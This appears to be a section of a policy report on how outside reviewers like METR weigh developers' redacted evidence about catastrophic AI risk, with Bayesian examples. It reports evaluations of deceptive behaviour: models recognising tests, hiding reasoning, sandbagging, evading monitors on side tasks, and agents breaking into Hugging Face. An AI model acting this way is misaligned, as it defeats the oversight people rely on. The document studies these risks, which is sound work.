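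Some of the five may well have misread the question, but a company that rechecks only the alarming answers will correct mistakes that overstate the risk and miss any that understate it. One of the five never directly gave a reassuring answer, so METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate and expected the company to revise it. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

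### What a redaction statement can tell readers

A reviewer who has seen the hidden evidence can spare readers much of this guesswork with a redaction statement, a short note on whether the developer removed anything and whether it mattered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a fairly full example. Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

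METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. They covered topics such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR considered only two items material to its assessment: estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Claude Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information. Readers of the review have little reason to suspect that the redactions hide bad news.

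Statements like this do not cover all withheld evidence, however. Anthropic's February argument about automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that the company had summarised or left out. METR did not review whether leaving evidence out was appropriate. A statement may also cover only one document. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had removed nothing from their review, but that statement did not cover what the company had removed from the public version of the risk report they were reviewing.

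In its 2026 pilot with four developers, METR's test for mentioning a redaction was whether it was highly relevant to METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that this test was subjective and that companies had removed several interesting supporting details without any note in the report. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each omission may have been reasonable, but readers can't check whether the omissions together made the report more favorable.

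### The silent exit

Because the same pilot let companies withdraw silently, readers know of four participants and can't tell whether there was ever a fifth.

This means a developer can leave after a bad result with little effect on outsiders' estimates. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that another developer joined, and that it would have left if the findings were unfavourable. With the same test probabilities as before, its absence from the report should raise their figure for that developer only from 2% to 2.1%. If METR had announced the developer as a participant at the start, and outsiders had been sure it would leave only over bad findings, its departure should raise the figure to 22%.

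The option to leave silently makes the findings about the four named companies a poor guide to companies that don't appear, because those with the worst results had the most reason to leave. It doesn't make the findings about the four wrong. It may also have affected how METR treated the companies that stayed, since each could threaten to leave. METR said it offered the option partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers, and fewer might have joined a first attempt without it.

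Announcing a review in advance discourages quiet withdrawal, even if the developer keeps a veto. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of the February argument about automated research, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that the review was under way. People would have noticed if the review never appeared, and Anthropic would have had to explain why.

### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

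The largest published case of withholding so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to conceal.

Mowshowitz (2026) inferred in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz regretted that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

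The silence calculation doesn't carry over directly, because METR saw the evidence and took it into account. If its judgement is sound, its conclusions already reflect the redacted material, and a reader who raised the risk again because of the redactions would be counting that material twice. But readers can't check that judgement, and according to Brinsa, METR wrote that they had to rely on it "much more than would be ideal". This matters because another expert might have read the same data differently. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

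Anthropic's stated reason is believable, and an innocent explanation is fairly likely, because competitors would want details of what makes research faster whether or not those details were reassuring. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that many readers found alarming, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to avoid bad news. But this is only moderate evidence of good faith, because the terms of the assessment gave METR control of its own conclusions, and Anthropic may not have known what they would be when it agreed.

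The stated reason also conveniently serves both safety and profit. If rivals learned to build powerful models faster, everyone might face more risk, and Anthropic would lose its lead. Byrne (2026), writing for the UK parliamentary committee that asked for the full text, thought the argument reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

### Should evidence about risk be public?

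Six weeks before METR's heavily redacted assessment came out, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions.

Cotra argues that rival companies mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. At present, those documents seldom contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it. Publishing more detail would also let outside scientists assess the methods. These scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from fast progress than a company's employees do. It would also expose weak evaluators, because few people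 will notice that a company has hired a friendly evaluator if only the verdict is published.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. Even so, Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR staff. Readers of the November assessment were in a much worse position.

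The case for confidentiality is strongest when a detail would help someone do harm and would teach readers little about the risk. In its 2025 review, METR judged that the benefit of publishing each redacted item would have been marginal or negative. Similarly, a reviewer can report how often a safeguard failed without publishing how to get past it. Evidence about research speed is harder to separate from sensitive details, because the measurements that would let an outsider judge how fast Anthropic is moving might also show a competitor which techniques are working.

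Developers may also stop looking for problems if they have to publish what they find. In the example with a 2% starting figure, the test has a 6.3% chance of an unfavourable result, and 78% of unfavourable results would be false alarms from safe models. A developer with a duty to publish can avoid the risk of an alarming headline by not running the test.

In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model firms that investigate their products more when they can keep bad findings to themselves, which can leave the public better off. This advantage disappears if firms must pay for any harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, because they then gain nothing by hiding risks from customers. It isn't clear that AI developers could pay for a catastrophe, so liability may not remove their incentive to withhold findings.

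This is a good argument against a duty that covers only tests a developer chooses to run, but it is much weaker against a rule that also requires certain tests or makes developers disclose which standard tests they skipped. It is also weaker when the results go to a reviewer in confidence, since the developer can explain a false alarm before it reaches the public. Looking harder for problems can also help a developer's case. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because this would make Anthropic's claims to have found nothing concerning more convincing.

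### What the reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should start with an inventory of all tests, including those whose results the developer won't share. Once the reviewer knows that a result exists, Dye's innocent explanation, that the developer has nothing to disclose, no longer applies. The inventory also shows how many results the developer chose from. Specific questions can turn up evidence that the developer had overlooked. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

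The developer should give a reason for each redaction, because a single reason for all of them doesn't let anyone judge what each one implies. A developer would withhold customer data whatever it showed, so its absence is almost no evidence about the risk. If the developer withholds a safety test score, the reviewer should ask whether the developer would have published a better one, and whether it has published similar scores before.

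Readers need to know whether the withheld items raise or lower the risk figure. Calling them "important" doesn't tell readers this. A reviewer who has seen the items can give one figure based on the public evidence alone and another based on all the evidence. Comparing the two shows the direction and reveals very little about the contents. If the reviewer hasn't seen the items, the developer can state the direction, but someone still needs to check that claim.

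METR has already done something close to this in words. In its review of the February argument about automated research, it wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's original report would probably not have persuaded it that the risk was very low. It said the private information Anthropic sent later pointed meaningfully towards a lower risk, but it still needed evidence from outside the company to agree that the risk was very low.

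## What happened when outside reviewers saw developers' evidence

METR's reviews since 2025 are the best public record of how a developer's private evidence changes an outsider's view. METR rates risk in words, so readers can't calculate by what factor its estimate changed. But in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR sorts its objections by severity and sometimes notes that private information removed an objection or made it less serious. In the March 2026 review, a "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a "significant" one makes a claim uncertain but doesn't change the conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably change it.

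### OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss, August 2025

METR assessed GPT-5 before OpenAI released it and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and operating outside human control, or by sabotaging an AI company. METR's tests showed what the model could do but not how OpenAI had trained it, so METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of factual questions. For example, METR asked whether training could have taught the model to keep its real reasoning out of the notes it writes while working.

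METR's conclusion relied partly on reassuring answers from OpenAI that METR had few ways to check. If a company would give a reassuring answer 95% of the time when it is true and, through error or dishonesty, 20% of the time when it is false, hearing that answer multiplies the odds that it is true by about 5, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

OpenAI also let METR read GPT-5's raw reasoning. In some runs, GPT-5 wrote that someone was probably testing it, so its good behaviour in those runs was weaker evidence of safety.

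The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a hostile user could make them, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that the retrained model still did not reach the company's "High" capability level. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests.

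According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. For instance, it replaced an outdated test and tried better supporting software for the model. OpenAI's conclusion stayed the same after these changes, but the reviewers had learned from the private details that the draft's evidence was weaker than it needed to be.

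### Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its "very low" rating was based on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

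METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its next autonomy threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5. It then asked for more detail on several points, including how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

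Most of this process brought METR closer to Anthropic's view. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Private evidence doesn't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's comments. The role of private evidence is clearer for Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the conclusion also covered that model and cited redacted information as its reason.

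The questions uncovered a problem on one subject, training pressure on the model's written reasoning, where Anthropic's first answer had been too reassuring. METR's main remaining disagreement also concerned the limits of written reasoning as evidence. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to write it down, and that Anthropic's evaluations might then miss it. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report's conclusion, but METR still considered such reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

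METR also thought Anthropic had understated what Opus 4 could do, because an expensive setup that made 1,000 attempts at a task and took a vote might let the model complete hour-long software tasks reliably. METR didn't think this changed the risk much, since sabotage would require far greater abilities. METR also disputed Anthropic's claim that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because such a model could mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

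### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The March review shows the effect of private evidence in the most detail, because METR marked the individual objections that changed after it corresponded with Anthropic. The table lists the main cases.

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR |
|---|---|
| How the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of Opus 4.5 | Less reassured. With METR's own measurements, this suggested that the earlier model's good behaviour might not carry over. |
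| More results from scans of whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking | More reassured. A significant issue became a minor one. |
| The scans had failed on 4% of the training tasks | Slightly less reassured, though a basic human check of those tasks removed much of the doubt. |
| A test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws, and the model's true score was probably lower | Slightly less worried about this skill, and slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments. |
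| Why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models | More reassured. METR dropped a minor issue. |

A single disclosure, like that of the flawed test, can push an estimate in both directions. Suppose a reviewer had assumed a 5% chance that any experiment contained an error that would make a dangerous model look safe. A clean result could then have a likelihood ratio of at most 20. If the disclosure raises that chance to 10%, the maximum falls to 10 for every clean experiment in the report, including those unrelated to side tasks.

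METR wrote that the redacted passages had not greatly influenced its conclusions. It agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but did not fully accept the argument for that rating. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment, and METR recorded its position on that claim as "uncertain".

METR doubted the report mainly because the alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise, and because the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere. The report also contained very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR didn't expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

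METR would also have added an assumption that Anthropic had left out, namely that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, and the model might have better opportunities for sabotage there. Access to Anthropic's files wouldn't be enough to check this assumption, since other companies would hold much of the relevant evidence.

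### Automated research, May 2026

In May METR published its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk as "very low" for Opus 4.6 and its weaker models, whatever field of research they might automate. METR agreed with the rating but thought the report didn't contain enough evidence to support it.

Much of the dispute concerned the survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 1%. A reviewer assessing a catastrophic risk mainly wants to know the difference between those two groups.

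The sample was also small. Even if all 16 people had answered "unlikely" without follow-up, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. But five of the 16 (31%) had first given another answer, and METR objected that Anthropic's summary counted one missing response as a negative one.

Surveying more people would help less than it seems, because colleagues can share the same blind spot. If each employee had an independent 80% chance of answering "unlikely" even if the model could replace a researcher, the probability of sixteen such answers would be only 2.8%, and a unanimous survey would have a likelihood ratio of about 35. The ratio drops to about 3 if there is also a 30% chance that everyone at the company underrates the model for the same reason, perhaps because nobody has yet built the software that would bring out its abilities. A thousand more respondents would then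 hardly raise the ratio.

METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. People can also err in the alarming direction, by overestimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Surveys like this are therefore weak evidence, whether the answers are reassuring or alarming.

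METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument focused on ruling out full automation, in which a model does the work of researchers without them. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before that, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. Even if the sixteen survey answers of "unlikely" were correct about full automation, they would not have been evidence against such a speedup. METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

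The private information Anthropic sent later was reassuring, but METR agreed mainly because of evidence from outside the company. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

That evidence built up after the model's release, so a reviewer asked to approve the launch couldn't have used most of it. METR's agreement also did little to support Anthropic's method, because the two organisations reached the same rating by largely separate routes and METR considered Anthropic's unsound.

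### Misalignment, October 2026

By the time METR reviewed the August risk report, Anthropic had become less confident about several risks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a cybersecurity point of view, the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". It raised the weapons rating because one of its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous material) had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months.

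The commentary gives the August rating for automated research as "low", with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. The commentary calls this rating unchanged, but Anthropic had argued for "very low" in February.

The classifier gap shows the risk of deferring to a developer because it knows more. In February Anthropic had far better information about its filters than any outsider, but part of what it believed was wrong. A reviewer who adopted the company's figure, assuming the company had checked, would have made the same error.

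Anthropic's argument for its misalignment rating started with the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without the company noticing. In the report's list of limitations, Anthropic says that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

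Jurkovic and colleagues at METR also judged the risk to be low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

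Weak monitoring makes a harmful action less likely to be stopped and a clean record less informative. Suppose a dangerous model is certain to cause one serious incident in a given period. If monitoring catches 90% of such incidents, a log with no incidents has a likelihood ratio of 10 and lowers an estimate of 2% to 0.2%. If monitoring catches only half, the ratio is 2 and the estimate falls only to 1%. A reviewer who learns that the monitoring is worse than expected should therefore recheck every reassuring figure based on it.

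Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was "low", but parties who agree for different reasons may disagree about the next model. The table shows this with invented numbers. A catastrophe requires the model to be capable enough, to have dangerous aims, and to get past the safeguards. The risk is the product of these three probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

| | Capable enough | Dangerous aims | Gets past safeguards | Risk |
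|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, current model | 2% | 25% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Developer, next model | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, next model | 50% | 25% | 20% | 2.5% |

The developer and the reviewer give similar estimates for the current model, but the developer relies on its alignment training and the reviewer relies on the model's lack of skill. Once the reviewer decides that the next model is more capable, their estimates differ by a factor of 25, though neither has learned anything new about alignment. If they had compared only their final figures for the current model, they would have missed this disagreement while there was still time to investigate it.

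### The speed of research, November 2026

METR assessed automated research again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much better access than it had in May. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

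Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

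When Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2, it was claiming to be below an important threshold. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version, which was less confident, to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's favour, the private version also stated that the company thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely to be too high than too low.

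In METR's companion assessment of the situation in October, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

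The private evidence appears to have raised METR's estimate. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made lasting acceleration look more plausible. METR also saw internal data on training and interviewed researchers. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

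In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's strongest internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR gave these estimates little weight. A large personal speed-up may do much less for the company's overall progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without it.

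Cotra, who didn't take part in the project or see the redacted text, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Some of this difference could come from the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If that rate was 1.2 times the pace in METR's baseline period, a doubling by METR's measure would be a factor of only 1.67 by Anthropic's.

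People at Anthropic who had seen the same data may have largely agreed with METR. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, as writing that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. If other senior staff shared that view, what the two organisations thought after examining the evidence was closer to each other's view than to Anthropic's public wording in August.

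### Inferring hidden evidence from a lower figure

METR's experience doesn't support a general assumption that a developer with a low estimate has seen reassuring private evidence. Anthropic's private answers about training tasks made METR less concerned, but the withheld monitoring examples and the scores of unreleased models made it more concerned.

An outsider who starts at 2% and hears the developer's 0.1% may see two possible explanations. The developer may have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 against catastrophe, which would bring the outsider to 0.1% on seeing it. Or the private evidence may be bad enough to double the outsider's odds, giving about 3.9%, and the developer's figure may be low for another reason, such as a low prior. An outsider who finds these explanations equally probable after hearing the figure should stay at 2%, the average of 0.1% and 3.9%. One who is 80%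 confident that the evidence is reassuring should move to about 0.9%, almost nine times the developer's figure.

METR accepted the overall risk rating in each of these reviews, even when the private evidence was worse than the public evidence. This counts against the idea that Anthropic was hiding proof of an imminent catastrophe. But a rating as broad as "low" could stay the same even if METR's probability estimate changed severalfold.

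The cases are also few, and most come from one reviewer and one developer that volunteered. METR's 2026 pilot also included Google and Meta, in line with METR's (2025) plan to assess each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. A combined assessment is of limited use for working out whether any one company's private evidence raised or lowered METR's estimate of the risk.

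In the November case, Anthropic's private estimate came with doubts that its public wording left out, so readers of the two versions could come away with different figures. This suggests that before trying to explain a gap, a reviewer should also ask for the developer's internal estimate and its stated uncertainty, because part of the gap may come from the public wording.

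## Asking each party to condition on the other's evidence

Cross-conditioning means asking each party what estimate it would give if it also had the other's evidence. If only the developer has private evidence, the developer instead estimates the risk without it. A reviewer who has read the developer's files can find out how much of the gap they explain by asking both sides for two estimates, one that uses the private evidence and one that leaves it out.

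### Four figures instead of two

Suppose the two sides write down these answers and reveal them at the same time.

| | Without the private evidence | With it | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 2% (odds of 1 to 49) | 0.41% (1 to 245) | 5 |
| Developer | 0.99% (1 to 100) | 0.1% (1 to 999) | about 10 |

The two sides' starting figures, 2% and 0.1%, are in opposite corners of the table, and their odds differ by a factor of about 20. The other two figures let us split that factor into roughly 5 × 2 × 2. The private evidence divides the reviewer's odds by 5. The developer thinks the same evidence is twice as strong, which contributes a factor of 2. The last factor of 2 comes from their priors, since the developer's odds before considering the evidence were about half the reviewer's.

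Each factor calls for a different response. The reviewer can accept the factor of 5 immediately and lower its figure to 0.41%, because that factor is the reviewer's own estimate of the evidence's strength. The residual gap, the difference that remains once both parties share the same definitions and evidence, is then a factor of about 4.

Half of the remaining gap comes from how much weight each side gives the tests. If safe models always pass, a ratio of 5 means a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time, and a ratio of 10 means it would pass 10% of the time. The two sides now know they disagree about whether that rate is 10% or 20%, which they could investigate by running the tests on models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

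The last factor of 2 comes from the priors, meaning here everything the two sides believed before accounting for the private evidence, including their readings of the public evidence. They can split this factor in the same way, by also giving estimates that leave out the published tests.

Dividing the gap this way only works in odds. In percentage points, the private evidence accounts for 1.59 points of the 1.9-point gap with the reviewer's figures but only 0.89 with the developer's, so either side could pick the calculation it preferred.

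### When the reviewer also has private evidence

Suppose the reviewer's 2% already reflects another company's confidential incident report, which the developer has never seen. Without the report, the reviewer would have said 1%. Each side can now give four figures, and the table assumes the developer would find the report as worrying as the reviewer did.

| Evidence taken into account | Reviewer | Developer |
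|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | 1% | 0.99% |
| Public evidence and the incident report | 2% | 2% |
| Public evidence and the developer's tests | 0.20% | 0.1% |
| Everything | 0.41% | 0.20% |

With only the public evidence, the two sides almost agree. The factor of 2 that had looked like a difference in priors came from the incident report. Once both sides have seen all the evidence, the developer should double its figure to 0.20%, and they disagree only about how strong the tests are. A reviewer who had asked only about the developer's evidence would have wrongly concluded that the two had different priors.

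The two sides should estimate the bottom row directly rather than calculate it from the others, because one piece of evidence can change how much another should count. If the incident report described a similar model that had recognised its safety tests, the developer might decide that its own clean tests had a ratio of only 2. Its estimate with all the evidence would then be about 1%, so the report would have raised it tenfold, though the report only doubles the estimate of someone who hasn't seen the tests.

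### Combining evidence without counting it twice

Sometimes the two sides can exchange figures but not evidence, and someone else has to combine the figures. Averaging them, the obvious method, loses information when the two people have different evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using an example from the philosopher David Christensen (a credence is the probability a person gives to something). A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague who works it out independently is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has just confirmed the answer.

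Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead, a rule they call Upco, which would make the doctor about 99.9% sure. The combined figure can therefore be more extreme than either original. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a proof by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The paper also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

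The rule would be badly wrong if applied directly to catastrophic risk. Multiplying the odds for 2% and 0.1% gives about 1 in 49,000, and neither side has evidence for a figure that low. In its basic form, the rule treats 50% as the estimate a person would give with no evidence, so it counts the shared belief that catastrophes are rare as two separate findings.

Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by dividing by whatever the two sides had in common:

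combined odds = reviewer's odds × developer's odds ÷ shared odds

Their example is three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If each gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, they have told each other nothing new. Plain multiplication would still raise the figure to 98%, while the corrected rule leaves it at 80%.

Suppose the developer and the reviewer agree on 2% after sharing the public evidence, and then each runs its own tests. The reviewer's tests are mildly alarming and double its odds of catastrophe, raising its figure to 3.9%. The developer's are reassuring and divide its odds by 20, lowering its figure to 0.1%. The average of the two figures is 2%, the same as before the tests. But the tests together favour safety by a factor of 10, and the corrected rule gives 0.2%. If the reviewer's tests had instead been mildly reassuring and halved its odds, the combined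 figure would be 0.05%, lower than either party's own figure.

These calculations assume that the two sets of tests are independent. If a dangerous model could recognise both as tests, the second set may add almost nothing. When both sides have read the same files, neither figure is based on evidence missing from the other, so multiplying is a mistake and a compromise between the figures is easier to defend.

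Averaging has other faults when there are several reviewers or several steps in an argument. The result can depend on the order of the conversations. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone at 30% who averages with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, but the opposite order gives 52.5%. Averaging can also imply a correlation that neither side believes in. Suppose both sides agree that two safeguards fail independently, but the developer thinks each fails 1% of the time and the reviewer thinks 20%. Their averages are 10.5% for each safeguard and about 2% for both failing together, but if the safeguards were independent, the chance of both failing would be only 1.1%.

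The correction also works for a party that tends to give low figures. If the reviewer believes the developer would say 0.5% with no evidence, an announcement of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of only 5, and the reviewer should move from 2% to 0.4%. With cross-conditioning, the reviewer can ask for that starting figure instead of guessing it.

### Asking about evidence that can't be shown

If the developer can't show its evidence even to the reviewer, both sides can still estimate the risk of catastrophe under different assumptions about what the evidence contains. A neutral person with access to the evidence writes several short descriptions of what it might contain, one of which is true. The descriptions might say that the company's monitors found no sabotage attempts in 2,000 simulated opportunities, or three, or forty. Both sides write down an estimate for each description before the neutral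 person reveals which one is true. The descriptions can leave out sensitive details, such as how the company trained the model.

The reviewer should allow for the description being wrong. Suppose the reviewer thinks a dangerous model would pass the tests 20% of the time and that, if it failed, there is a 5% chance the neutral person would describe the result as clean anyway. The probability of a "clean" description for a dangerous model is then 24%. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 4.2, and the reviewer's figure falls to 0.49% instead of 0.41%. A reviewer with serious doubts about the neutral person would lower the figure much less.

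The reviewer can also use hypothetical questions to check the developer's own figures. The developer's estimate was 0.99% without the evidence and 0.1% with it. The reviewer can ask how likely the developer thought a clean result was, and what its estimate would have been after a bad one. If the developer thought a clean result was 94% likely, its estimate after a bad result should have been about 15%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, must average 0.99%.

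If the developer answers that a bad result would have raised its figure only to 2%, its answers are inconsistent. The average would be about 0.2%, which is the figure it should have given without the evidence. The evidence then has a ratio of about 2 instead of 10. The developer may have exaggerated its earlier uncertainty, which makes the tests look more persuasive than they were, or it may not have thought seriously about what a bad result would mean. Either way, the reviewer should ask again before using the 0.99%.

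### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the closest published experiment with conditional questions about AI risk. It brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and had them work together to find out why they disagreed, a method called "adversarial collaboration". *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study.

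Eleven participants were sceptical of the risk. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

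| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210, which is still ten times the gap between the developer and the reviewer. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these would have answers by 2030. They estimated how likely each answer was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if they learned it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package contains these conditional forecasts and the code for analysing them.

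The institute scored each crux in two ways. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Both are averages over the possible answers. The table shows an example for one yes-or-no crux, using invented forecasts.

| | Chance of "yes" | Forecast now | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" |
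|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 30% | 20% | 27% | 17% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.12% | 0.75% | 0.05% |

A "yes" would move the concerned participant's estimate by 7 percentage points, and a "no" would move it by 3. A simple measure of the value of information is the expected size of this change. With a 30% chance of a "yes", that is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.2 points. For the sceptic it is only 0.13 points.

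Calculating the value of discrimination also requires a probability of "yes" for the pair, such as their average of 20%. The gap is now 19.9 points. It would be 26.3 after a "yes" and 17 after a "no", which gives an expected gap of 18.8. The crux should therefore narrow the gap by about 1.1 points, or 5% of its current size.

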